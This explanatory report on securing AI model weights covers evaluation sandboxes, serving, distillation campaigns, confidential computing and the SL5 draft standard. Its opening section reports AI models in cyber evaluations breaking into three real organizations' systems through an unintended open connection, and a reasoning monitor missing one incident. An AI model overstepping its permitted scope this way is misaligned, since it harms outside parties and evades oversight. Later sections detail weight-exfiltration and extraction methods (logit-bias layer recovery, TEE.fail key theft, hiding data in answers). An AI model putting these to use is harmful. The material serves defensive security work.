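On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its cybersecurity evaluations had lacked this control. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the tests ran in environments provided by the security company Irregular. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

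Anthropic began looking for such cases on July 23, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, the earliest from April. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, which it had missed because its first search overlooked some of the transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

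Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that doesn't measure how often the boundary was missing. A run counted only if the model used the open connection to break into something. Anthropic has not said how many runs had an open connection that the model never used or used harmlessly.

The evaluations had no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems or customer data, so an analyst who rated the sandbox by what the company could lose from it would have rated it low. But outsiders were at risk because of what the model could do with a connection. Anthropic drew a similar lesson, writing that capable models are a substantial threat even in environments that contain nothing sensitive. The rating for such a sandbox should depend on the model's abilities as well as the data.

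Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. It stopped all cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs of the problem, and resumed them after adding more layers:

- Evaluations run without internet access by default, and evaluators verify this before each one.
- Before testing starts, evaluators have the model itself try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.
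- Prompts state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") and do not merely claim that no connection exists.
- A monitor watches each run and ends it if the model goes beyond the permitted scope.

In Anthropic's tests, the new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. Another type of monitor, which reviews the model's written reasoning afterwards, missed one of the incidents because it treated the environment as simulated based on that reasoning. Closing the connection doesn't depend on interpreting what the model writes, so it should remain the main control.

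Anthropic's explanation has changed. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it also blamed the models for reasoning in a biased way about whether the systems were real and for acting recklessly, though it still believed the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been offline. METR has agreed to investigate independently, but so far the account is mostly Anthropic's own.

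Problems can also arise when internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe cases, such as a model submitting a sensitive form on a real website. An arrow labeled "web access" wouldn't show whether the model may submit forms or only read pages, so the label should state the permitted actions.

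Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company also dropped some public evaluations and rebuilt others so they no longer reach live sites.

### What a diagram leaves out

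A diagram becomes outdated as engineers change the system. Shostack recommends paying particular attention to changes that add a trust boundary, even indirectly. In his example, a program that used to get its settings from an administrator starts getting them over the network, so it now has to check data it could previously trust. A training team might make a similar change by moving some rollout workers to a rented data center. The team can require an updated diagram before it approves any such change.

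The usual fix for outdated diagrams is to generate them from live configuration. Software reads the firewall rules, cloud settings and account permissions, then draws every connection they allow. It can draw a second diagram from network logs, showing the connections machines actually use. If either diagram has an arrow missing from the hand-drawn version, someone has to explain it or close the connection.

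This also helps because hand-drawn diagrams tend to show only intended flows. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations, it found that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. A diagram based on the original design would have left out any connections these misconfigurations opened.

Generated diagrams show that two machines can communicate, but not whether they exchange weights or harmless status messages, so people still have to label the arrows. The developer's software also may not be able to read a partner's configuration. In that case, the simplest check is to try to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox, which should fail. The evaluator should repeat this check after every change.

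A diagram can't replace the asset list's entries for research insights, because no configuration file records what people know. Membership lists for research compartments can help keep those entries current.

The diagram also doesn't show people's assumptions. Anthropic and Irregular could each have drawn the same closed boundary around the sandbox, and both would have been wrong. For each boundary, the developer should record who is responsible for it, how that person tests it and when it last passed.

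## Serving a model to users

The last flow in the pipeline carries an approved model from the checkpoint store to the machines that answer customers. These machines hold the weights in readable form while continuously taking requests from strangers. An attacker could try to copy the weights, work out part of them from the model's answers, or train another model to imitate the original. Encryption can help against copying but not against imitation, which requires only the answers that the developer sells.

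### Why serving exposes weights so widely

Serving usually needs the most copies of the weights, more than three-quarters of the total in the trillion-parameter example. A popular model runs in several regions and often on several companies' clouds, since one cloud may not have enough chips. Each cloud company has its own administrators, repair staff and suppliers, and some of them may be able to reach a machine that holds the weights.

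Encryption protects stored weights well, but accelerators, the chips that do a model's calculations, need them decrypted. A server therefore fetches the decryption key when it starts and keeps the decrypted weights in memory while it runs.

A serving machine processes text and files from anyone with an account, while a training cluster mostly runs the developer's own jobs. A flaw in the serving software could let an outsider run programs on the machine that holds the weights. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported such a flaw, which it called ShadowMQ, in several widely used serving programs. The programs accepted internal messages in a format that can run code when the receiver opens it, and programmers had copied the unsafe code from one project to another. An attacker first had to reach the internal connection, so a well-separated network would have made the attack much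 harder.

Engineers also update serving software often, to fix faults or make answers cheaper to generate. Each update puts new code on machines that hold the weights, but postponing updates leaves known flaws unpatched.

### One request, from the user's device and back

Suppose a programmer asks a model to find a bug in a file. The request might take this route:

| Step | What happens | Who can see the text | What they could change |
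|---|---|---|---|
| User's device | An app packages the question and the file | The user and any malicious program on the device | The question, or the answer on the screen |
| Internet | The app sends the request over an encrypted connection | Nobody, but network operators see its size and timing | They can delay or block it |
| Reseller, if there is one | The reseller forwards the request from its own account | The reseller | The question, the answer or the choice of model |
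| Front door | A server decrypts the request and checks the account and its limits | The developer's operators, and sometimes a cloud company | Which model receives the request, if any |
| Safety layer | Software adds the developer's instructions and checks for misuse | The staff who run it | The instructions and the refusals |
| Scheduler | Software picks a replica and groups the request with others | Its administrators | The destination, including the wrong customer's session |
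| Host computer | Software turns the text into tokens and passes them to the accelerator | The machine's administrators | The text, the software and the weights |
| Accelerator | The chip combines the tokens with the weights to produce an answer | Programs with access to its memory | The answer and the weights |
| Return | Software checks the answer, may remove the model's reasoning, logs the exchange and sends the answer | Anyone who can read the logs | The answer and the record |

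Only the host computer and the accelerator handle the weights, so the developer can let engineers change the entry point for user requests and the safety layer fairly freely, while requiring stricter approval for code that runs on the host or accelerator. Changes to the other steps still carry risk because those steps handle customers' secrets.

Microsoft researchers showed in *Whisper Leak* (2025) that the size and timing of encrypted messages can reveal the topic of a conversation while the model streams its answer. Several providers responded by adding random padding to their messages.

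### Recovering part of a model through its interface

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that an ordinary customer could recover one layer of a commercial model. Their attack relied on the way a language model chooses its next token. The earlier layers produce a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the model's width. The final layer, a table of weights called *W*, turns that list into a score for each of the *v* tokens in the model's vocabulary:

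scores = *W* × list

A vocabulary might contain 50,000 tokens, but if the width is 1,024, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways. An attacker who collects the scores for 2,000 different prompts will find that 1,024 sets are enough to reconstruct all the others, and so learns the width. The attacker can also recover *W* from the same scores, except for an unknown change of coordinates that leaves every score the same.

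The API showed customers probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let them add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used bonuses to move tokens into the visible list a few at a time, then subtracted the bonuses to get the original scores.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that used API queries to recover the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada (hidden width 1,024) and babbage (2,048), for less than $20. The attack also found the hidden width of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the paper estimated that recovering that model's final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One defense is to stop customers from adjusting the scores of chosen tokens (logit bias) in requests that also return token probabilities.

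The final layer is a small part of a large model. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a width of 16,000, it would have 3.2 billion weights, or about 0.3% of a trillion-parameter model. A thief couldn't run the model with that layer alone, although a competitor could learn something about the model's design from the width.

Nobody appears to have publicly recovered all the weights of a frontier model through its interface, and later work has not made this look close. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025), Finlayson and colleagues described another geometric pattern that a model's weights leave in its probabilities. They extracted the pattern from small models but concluded that practical obstacles prevented extraction from models of commercial size.

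### The 2026 distillation campaigns

Distillation, or training one model on a stronger model's answers, doesn't require the stronger model's weights. It is a standard technique when the same company owns both models. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, explains that authorized developers can also train on the stronger model's internal activations, while outsiders often have only covert or indirect access.

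In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges in total:

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Anthropic's basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, and replies that avoid political censorship | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
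| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool use, computer control and vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fit its public product plans |

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in normal use. Anthropic could see the pattern only by looking across accounts, where similar prompts arrived tens of thousands of times. Claude wasn't commercially available in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These services mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests and replaced accounts that Anthropic banned.

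Some prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Such reasoning is especially useful for training because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. Nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, widened the accusation. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) as well as the original three. The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence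 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a hedged claim of awareness and does not mean the government directed the work.

The accused companies have said little. When TechInformed covered Anthropic's February post, it reported that none of the original three had replied publicly. The six companies accused by the agencies did not immediately respond either, according to Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the agencies' accusations as a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the gains in its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the architecture, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

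### What the published evidence supports

Anthropic's account is specific and plausible, but it includes no logs that outsiders could check. The agencies' advisory is not fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic had already said it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it sells the model and uses the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

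The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory appears to contain at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates as written can't be right. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download and use.

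Heavy use of a model doesn't prove distillation either. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code for its own programming, which could have broken Anthropic's access rules without producing any training data. Anthropic says that the traffic it counted differed from normal use.

The least certain claim is that distillation is "the core" of the six companies' development. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns and did not measure how much the answers improved any model. The effect could still be large, because post-training uses much less data than pretraining. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones would be a substantial addition to a similar dataset.

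Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to tell from a finished model whether it was distilled from another. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, and the White House soon claimed that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, found K3 identifying itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that Claude's text was in the training data, but it doesn't show how the text got there, since the public web contains many of Claude's answers. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some highlighted K3's technical innovations.

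Both explanations could be partly true. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation mainly affect post-training. A company could design and pretrain a model itself and then refine it using answers from another company's model.

Chinese companies aren't the only ones that have trained models on a competitor's outputs. Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*.

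### Why outputs are an asset

One answer about a bug has little value to a competitor, but millions of answers can teach its model a skill that took years to develop. They may also be cheap to collect. If each of the 13 million exchanges MiniMax allegedly had produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, together they would cost $390,000. The length and price are assumptions, and long coding sessions would cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

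A developer has to protect its model's outputs as a collection rather than one by one, and its asset list should separate the different kinds of output. Internal activations should stay on the serving machines. The developer should tightly limit access to full probabilities and raw reasoning, which reveal more than a finished answer. It can sell finished answers freely in ordinary amounts, but should watch for coordinated accounts that collect them in bulk. It should also protect its own logs, because a thief who copied them would have outputs to train on without sending a request.

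Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. It might learn some refusals from the original's answers, but the company training it can discard those examples. Google Cloud treats unauthorized distillation as theft of intellectual property and recommends that anyone offering a model as a service monitor its API for signs of extraction.

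Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs of this siphoning, including accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately. One company sees only part of a campaign that uses several providers. The Insider reports that in April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about such attempts through the Frontier Model Forum.

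Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes a newer defense at Anthropic called "preserved thinking". It stops users from editing the conversation history, because such edits could help them extract the model's reasoning. None of these measures can take back answers that another company has already saved.

### How confidential computing protects the weights

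Confidential computing deals with the copying of weights from machines that other people manage. It uses hardware to keep a program's data unreadable to the machine's owner and administrators. A server could load a model like this:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software as the server starts.
2. A chip signs the hashes with a private key that its manufacturer built in. The signed statement, called an attestation, is evidence of which software is running on which kind of chip.
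3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.
4. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected part of that server can read.
5. The server decrypts the weights inside the protected environment. The main processor encrypts whatever it writes to the server's ordinary memory, and it exchanges data with the accelerator over an encrypted connection.

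A cloud administrator who copied the server's disk or ordinary memory would get only encrypted data. If the administrator changed the serving software, its hash would change, so the key service would not release the key.

The same method can protect users' prompts. A user's device could check the attestation and encrypt the prompt so that only the approved software can read it. Staff would then be unable to see the text in the systems that receive and schedule requests.

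The key service and its approved list then become as sensitive as the weights. Someone who can add an entry to the list can get the key released to a malicious program. The developer also has to remove old versions from the list promptly, or an intruder could run one with a known flaw and still pass the check.

### Limits on current accelerators

An attestation shows which program is running, not whether the program is safe. If approved software has a flaw like the one Oligo found, an attacker may be able to read the weights from inside the protected environment. Confidential computing also does not prevent distillation or recovery of a model's final layer, since both use outputs that the approved software is meant to send.

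The SL5 draft acknowledges that physical attacks are a more basic problem. Nvidia's H100, for example, does not encrypt the fast memory that holds the weights during use. It relies on the difficulty of tapping memory inside the same package as the processor. That is a reasonable defense against a dishonest technician with an hour of access, but a much weaker one against a state that can take the chip to a laboratory.

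The main processor's memory is easier to reach. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a homemade probe between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processors encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way each time, so the researchers could recognize repeated values. They used this to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems that were supposed to be secure, including attestation keys from Intel's systems.

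An attacker who has an attestation key can sign a false statement that an unprotected machine is running approved software. The researchers showed that such statements could also defeat the protection of Nvidia's accelerators. In the loading process above, the key service would then send the decryption key to the attacker's machine.

The attack requires physical access to a server and control of its software, so a remote intruder can't carry it out alone, but a dishonest data center employee might. A developer can reduce the risk by releasing keys only to specific machines whose location it knows, and by controlling who may open those machines. Confidential computing is therefore a useful addition to guarded buildings, but it can't replace them on current hardware.

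### What serving restrictions cost

The slowdown from confidential computing may be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical requests and almost none for larger models and longer texts. These tests don't show how large the slowdown would be for a frontier model spread across many accelerators, which constantly exchange data.

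Interruptions to the service may matter more. If an engineer installs an update before its hash is on the approved list, every restarted server will fail to get the key. Keeping weights in fewer places also leaves fewer alternatives when one fails. Suppose each of two clouds is available 99.9% of the time, their failures are independent, and either can handle all the traffic. Customers would lose about 8.8 hours of service a year with one cloud and about half a minute with both. For a hospital or an emergency service, that difference could justify the additional copies.

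Restrictions on outputs directly affect outside researchers, who can use token probabilities to measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, edited conversations to test how it responds to a small change, and visible reasoning to look for deception. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups because distillers often exploited those routes, which also affects honest users.

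The agencies' most debatable advice is to alter the answers given to users suspected of distilling the model. Help Net Security reports that providers could limit the depth of reasoning, vary its style or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers without knowing it.

Many innocent customers could be affected. Suppose 24,000 of a service's 10 million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 22,800 distillers and 49,880 innocent customers, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would be innocent. When an account is only suspected, a lower usage limit or an identity check would be better than secretly altered answers, because the customer would notice it and could appeal. It makes sense to reserve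 altered answers for confirmed campaigns and to exclude medical advice, security work and other uses in which a worse answer could hurt someone.

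## Dividing the network by asset class: the SL5 draft standard

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network for a developer that uses its most dangerous models only internally and closes every outside connection. A public service, by contrast, has to run weights on machines that process strangers' requests. Within the SL5 network, the weights have a second boundary of their own.

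### Who wrote the draft, and for what purpose

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, began in March 2025. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer could adopt it within six months of deciding to. Contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, data center operators and former US officials, but they don't necessarily endorse the whole draft.

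The draft standard is intended mainly for a developer close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect a frontier model's value to come by then more from research inside the company than from sales to customers. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, AI will probably reach that point before any developer reaches SL5.

The draft is an overlay on NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a large catalog of security controls. An overlay keeps the original controls and adds guidance or fills in blanks. For example, one NIST control requires an organization to prevent data theft and test its defenses, and the draft adds that hardware must limit how fast data can leave the systems holding the weights. NIST did not write this overlay and is developing its own series for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems.

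Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft standard came out in March 2026 and covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues updated a copy on June 4 without changing the version number.

### The zones

The draft divides both the network and the buildings. The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to outside networks. Weight enclaves are isolated zones within it for covered models, which are those a developer considers dangerous enough to need SL5.

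| Zone | Assets and programs inside | What may cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Staging area | Outside data awaiting screening | Data that passes can move inward |
| SL5 network | Research code, experiments, less dangerous models and staff workstations | Encrypted traffic between the developer's own protected sites, and nothing to outside networks |
| Weight enclave | Covered models and the systems that train, fine-tune, run or examine them | Inward: signed code and requests. Outward: answers and results up to a fixed rate, with larger transfers on encrypted drives |

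Every machine on the SL5 network has to be in a Red Zone, a physically hardened area with sealed walls, no wireless devices and shielding against electronic emissions. Researchers therefore can't connect from home, and a branch office needs its own Red Zone to connect. A Black Zone can be in the same building as a Red Zone, but it has no network path to protected information.

Thiergart and colleagues describe the enclaves as air-gapped too, but programs elsewhere on the SL5 network can send requests to a model in an enclave and receive its answers. Each enclave therefore has a narrow, controlled connection to the network around it, while that network has no outside connection.

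### From the type of asset to the rule

Most of these rules follow from an asset's size, the harm its theft would do and how people need to use it.

| Asset | Relevant property | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Covered weights | Very large, and most people need only the model's answers | Keep them in an enclave with a slow outbound connection |
| Programs that handle the weights | Small, but able to copy or alter the weights | Test and sign them before they enter |
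| Research code and findings | Small, and researchers change them constantly | Keep them on the SL5 network, outside the enclaves |
| Outputs of covered models | Useful only if they leave the enclave, but a thief could distill them | Send out no more than the work requires |
| Less dangerous models | Theft would do less harm | Run them outside the enclaves |

Code and findings are small enough to steal even over a slow connection, so their protection depends on the air gap, the Red Zones and any research compartments the developer sets up. An intruder who got into the SL5 network but not an enclave could still take a great deal of research.

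### Approved code inside an enclave

An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Each program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it enters, and the AI accelerators check the signature again before running it. The draft also bans interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command, sees the result and types another. The ban is needed because a signed program that ran whatever a researcher typed would let unsigned code bypass these checks.

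Suppose a researcher wants to find out which internal activations of a covered model change when it lies. The work might go like this:

1. The researcher writes the program on the SL5 network and tries it on a less dangerous model.
2. Reviewers test the program and sign it.
3. The program runs in the enclave and analyzes the activations there.
4. A short table of results comes out.

The analysis has to happen inside because activations are so large. If the model has 100 layers, each producing 16,000 two-byte numbers per token, a 1,000-token prompt produces 3.2 GB of activations. Sending them out at 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) would take about seven hours.

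The delay would probably bother researchers more than the limited bandwidth. If each approval takes two hours, someone who normally tries ten versions of a program in an eight-hour day could try only four in sequence. A developer could reduce the delay by approving flexible tools in advance, but the more flexible a tool is, the harder it is to rule out misuse.

Signatures also can't guarantee that approved operations are safe in combination. An intruder who controls the host computer might run individually harmless operations in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip's built-in software enforce an approved order, or merging several operations into one that reviewers can examine as a whole. They don't yet know whether either approach is practical for training or for interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings.

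Experiments that AI models write and run take place outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges, because a model might produce thousands of programs a day, far more than people could review. If the confinement fails, the enclave's boundary still protects the weights but not the research outside it.

### How long the outbound limit delays a thief

The draft requires hardware to cap the rate at which data leaves an enclave, so an intruder who controls the software can't raise the cap. The time to copy the weights is their size in bits divided by that rate. The trillion-parameter model's weights take up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, so copying them takes 4.4 hours at 1 gigabit per second (Gbit/s) and 185 days at 1 Mbit/s.

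Compression reduces these times in proportion. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a thief can compress weights much further than a developer would, because the thief doesn't need to run them in compressed form. The thief can decompress them later and repair the damage with further training.

| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
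|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights at 2 bytes per parameter | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 185 days |
| Weights at 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 4.6 days | 46 days |
| RAND's planning assumption, 10 times smaller | 200 GB | 27 minutes | 1.9 days | 18.5 days |
| 16 times smaller | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | 11.6 days |
| 100 times smaller | 20 GB | 2.7 minutes | 4.4 hours | 1.9 days |

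The evidence for the last two rows is limited. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model by a factor of about 16, and after repair it lost only 1.6% accuracy on a general knowledge test. A 7-billion-parameter model was compressed slightly less but received much less repair training, and it scored 48.5% on the same test, where guessing would score about 25%. For higher compression, they measured how closely the restored weights matched the originals in a 70-billion-parameter model, which is weaker evidence that the model would still work well. Nobody has published such a test on a frontier model, but larger models seemed easier to compress, so a cautious developer should plan for at least 16-fold compression.

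Planning for the 100-fold case would make an enclave hard to use. For the theft to take 185 days, the developer would have to lower the limit to 10,000 bits per second. At about 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 300 tokens per second, shared by everyone using the model.

A thief might also settle for part of the model. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less, but RAND thinks a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous. A quarter of the 4-bit weights is 125 GB, which takes 11.6 days to transfer at 1 Mbit/s. If the thief already has a closely related earlier version and needs only the 2–5% of weights that changed, the transfer takes four to nine days, even without compression.

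Storing the same weights in several enclaves also weakens the limit. An intruder who breaks into three enclaves could take a third of the weights from each and finish in a third of the time. The developer should therefore apply the limit to the combined outbound capacity of all enclaves that hold the model.

Thiergart and colleagues say the limit can prevent theft even if nobody notices the attempt. That is true only if the theft would take longer than the weights remain worth stealing. Otherwise, the limit mainly gives defenders more time. In a simple calculation of the kind Brown and colleagues use, defenders have a fixed chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 1%, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 89% for a thief who needs 11.6 days.

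### When legitimate output uses up the limit

The outbound limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer needs other controls when they aren't. For example, if the small distilled model described earlier inherits a dangerous skill and qualifies as a covered model, its 5 GB of compressed weights could leave in 11 hours at 1 Mbit/s.

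Internal use can also produce too much output. If 10,000 AI agents each generate 50 tokens per second, they produce about 16 Mbit/s of text. The draft suggests removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, combining results, or sending only a plan for less capable models to carry out. If reasoning makes up 90% of the text, removing it reduces the traffic to 1.6 Mbit/s.

A public service can't limit its output as tightly, because customers pay for that output. Suppose a service normally sends out 4 MB of answers per second, or about a million tokens. At that rate, 2 TB of weights would leave in about 5.8 days, or in under nine hours if compressed 16 times. The limit has to be higher than 4 MB per second to handle busy periods, so it can't make theft take longer than this without also cutting off customers.

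An intruder who used all that capacity would disrupt the service and probably attract attention. Brown and colleagues therefore consider an intruder who hides stolen data in answers sent to accounts the intruder controls. If those accounts received 1% of the output and that share consisted entirely of stolen data, extracting the uncompressed weights would take 579 days, and extracting weights compressed 16-fold would take 36 days. Hiding the data in plausible text would take longer, but the intruder could shorten the time by adding accounts.

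A public service therefore has to check the content of outgoing data as well as its volume. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) combines checks on a model's output with limits on outgoing data and identity checks on customers. It also recommends sending messages only in reply to incoming requests. That would stop a compromised server from initiating a transfer, though an intruder with customer accounts could send the requests.

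Shorter answers would allow a lower limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model rewrite its answers more concisely and then compressed them to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio, the service's 4 MB per second (32 Mbit/s) would shrink to roughly 1 Mbit/s. On coding and math tests, choosing more compressible answers did not reduce their quality. But each customer's device would need to run a small language model to decompress the answers, and some customers need the exact original wording.

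Rinberg and colleagues also tested a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a stronger one ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer. On easier benchmarks, the small model corrected 23–72% of the answers it had got wrong and a stronger one had got right. Much of this gain came from giving the small model more time to reason. On school math problems, for example, it corrected 23% with the stronger model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions. The method is far from ready to replace ordinary answers.

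### Why public serving needs a separate design

The SL5 network contains no systems that the public can reach, so a developer that wants to sell access to a covered model needs copies of the weights outside that network. Keeping the internal copy in an enclave would then do little to keep the weights secret, though it could still protect that copy from tampering.

The draft therefore suits models that a developer keeps for its own use. A developer could keep its strongest model internal and sell a weaker one, after testing to confirm that the weaker one is below every danger threshold. If it has to sell the strongest model, it could build separate serving enclaves with higher outbound limits, output checks and confidential computing. Those enclaves would have to accept requests from the internet, so they wouldn't meet the draft's requirements.

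### Anthropic's outbound limits

Anthropic, which serves the public, has adopted a version of the outbound limit. When it activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls," which limit outbound traffic from the secure environments that hold its weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is copying the weights.

In its accompanying report, Anthropic called this control more experimental than most of the 100-plus others it was adding. It hoped to lower the limits until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised many of its systems. It also considered the limits a step toward air-gapped networks, which it thought weights and other key assets might eventually need.

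Anthropic did not publish the limit, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also did not say whether the limit is enforced by hardware, as the SL5 draft requires, or by software that an intruder might change. ASL-3 was designed to stop weaker attackers than SL5 was, so its limits may be much looser.

To set limits on outbound traffic, Anthropic had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. It reported that this work improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions, a more modest benefit than stopping a theft. Any developer could get the same benefit by measuring its outbound traffic before limiting it.

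### Training across several sites

Each weight enclave has to be in one physical facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this could make training across several sites impossible or require very different methods.

The difficulty is how often the sites must exchange data. In a common arrangement, each site processes different training examples and calculates how the weights should change. The sites then average these changes, called gradients, so that they all continue with the same model. For the trillion-parameter model, one set of gradients at 2 bytes per parameter is 2 TB. If a training step takes a minute, the sites would normally exchange gradients 1,440 times a day.

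Under the draft, the sites would have to exchange data on encrypted drives. A courier who delivers 14 TB in 12 hours averages 2.6 Gbit/s, which is enough for occasional exchanges. But the sites would have to train separately between deliveries, and their models would diverge. The draft mentions reinforcement learning with one exchange a day as a speculative example. The sites could not send each other weight changes after every step, as Cursor does.

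Reinforcement learning at a single site fits the rules better, because the trainer and rollout workers can share an enclave. If the code a model writes for its tasks runs outside the enclave, only the model's commands are subject to the outbound limit.

The rule against linking enclaves also affects backups. A second copy of a checkpoint needs its own enclave at another site, and the developer has to deliver the copy there on a drive. With daily deliveries, a fire could destroy a day or more of training progress, and staff would have to account for every drive.

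### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate the total cost. For links between other parts of the SL5 network, they require at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. They don't know whether such devices could protect a long-distance link between enclaves from the most capable states. If they can, the rule that makes multi-site training so difficult might be relaxed. A developer planning a large data center needs to know this before deciding how many sites to build.

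The draft also doesn't set a figure for the outbound limit. Each developer would have to choose one based on its models and the attackers it expects, and a developer that underestimated compression could choose a limit ten times too high. The draft doesn't decide whether an enclave needs its own building, room or just rack of machines, or how protected sites should share power and cooling.

Another unresolved question is who should certify the buildings. In the draft, the developer's chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a Red Zone meets the standard. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this gives enough assurance compared with government accreditation. An outside inspection would be more convincing, since a developer under pressure to start a training run has a strong reason to approve its own building.

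## Who may reach the weights, and with whose approval

A sealed building and a slow outbound connection do little to stop an employee who has permission to take the weights out. A developer therefore has to decide what each person may do with the weights. Many employees need to use an unreleased model, but very few need to open its files.

### Five kinds of access

"Access to the weights" can mean several things:

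- Using the model means sending it requests and receiving answers.
- Running approved code means starting a reviewed program that trains, tests or examines the model, and receiving only the results.
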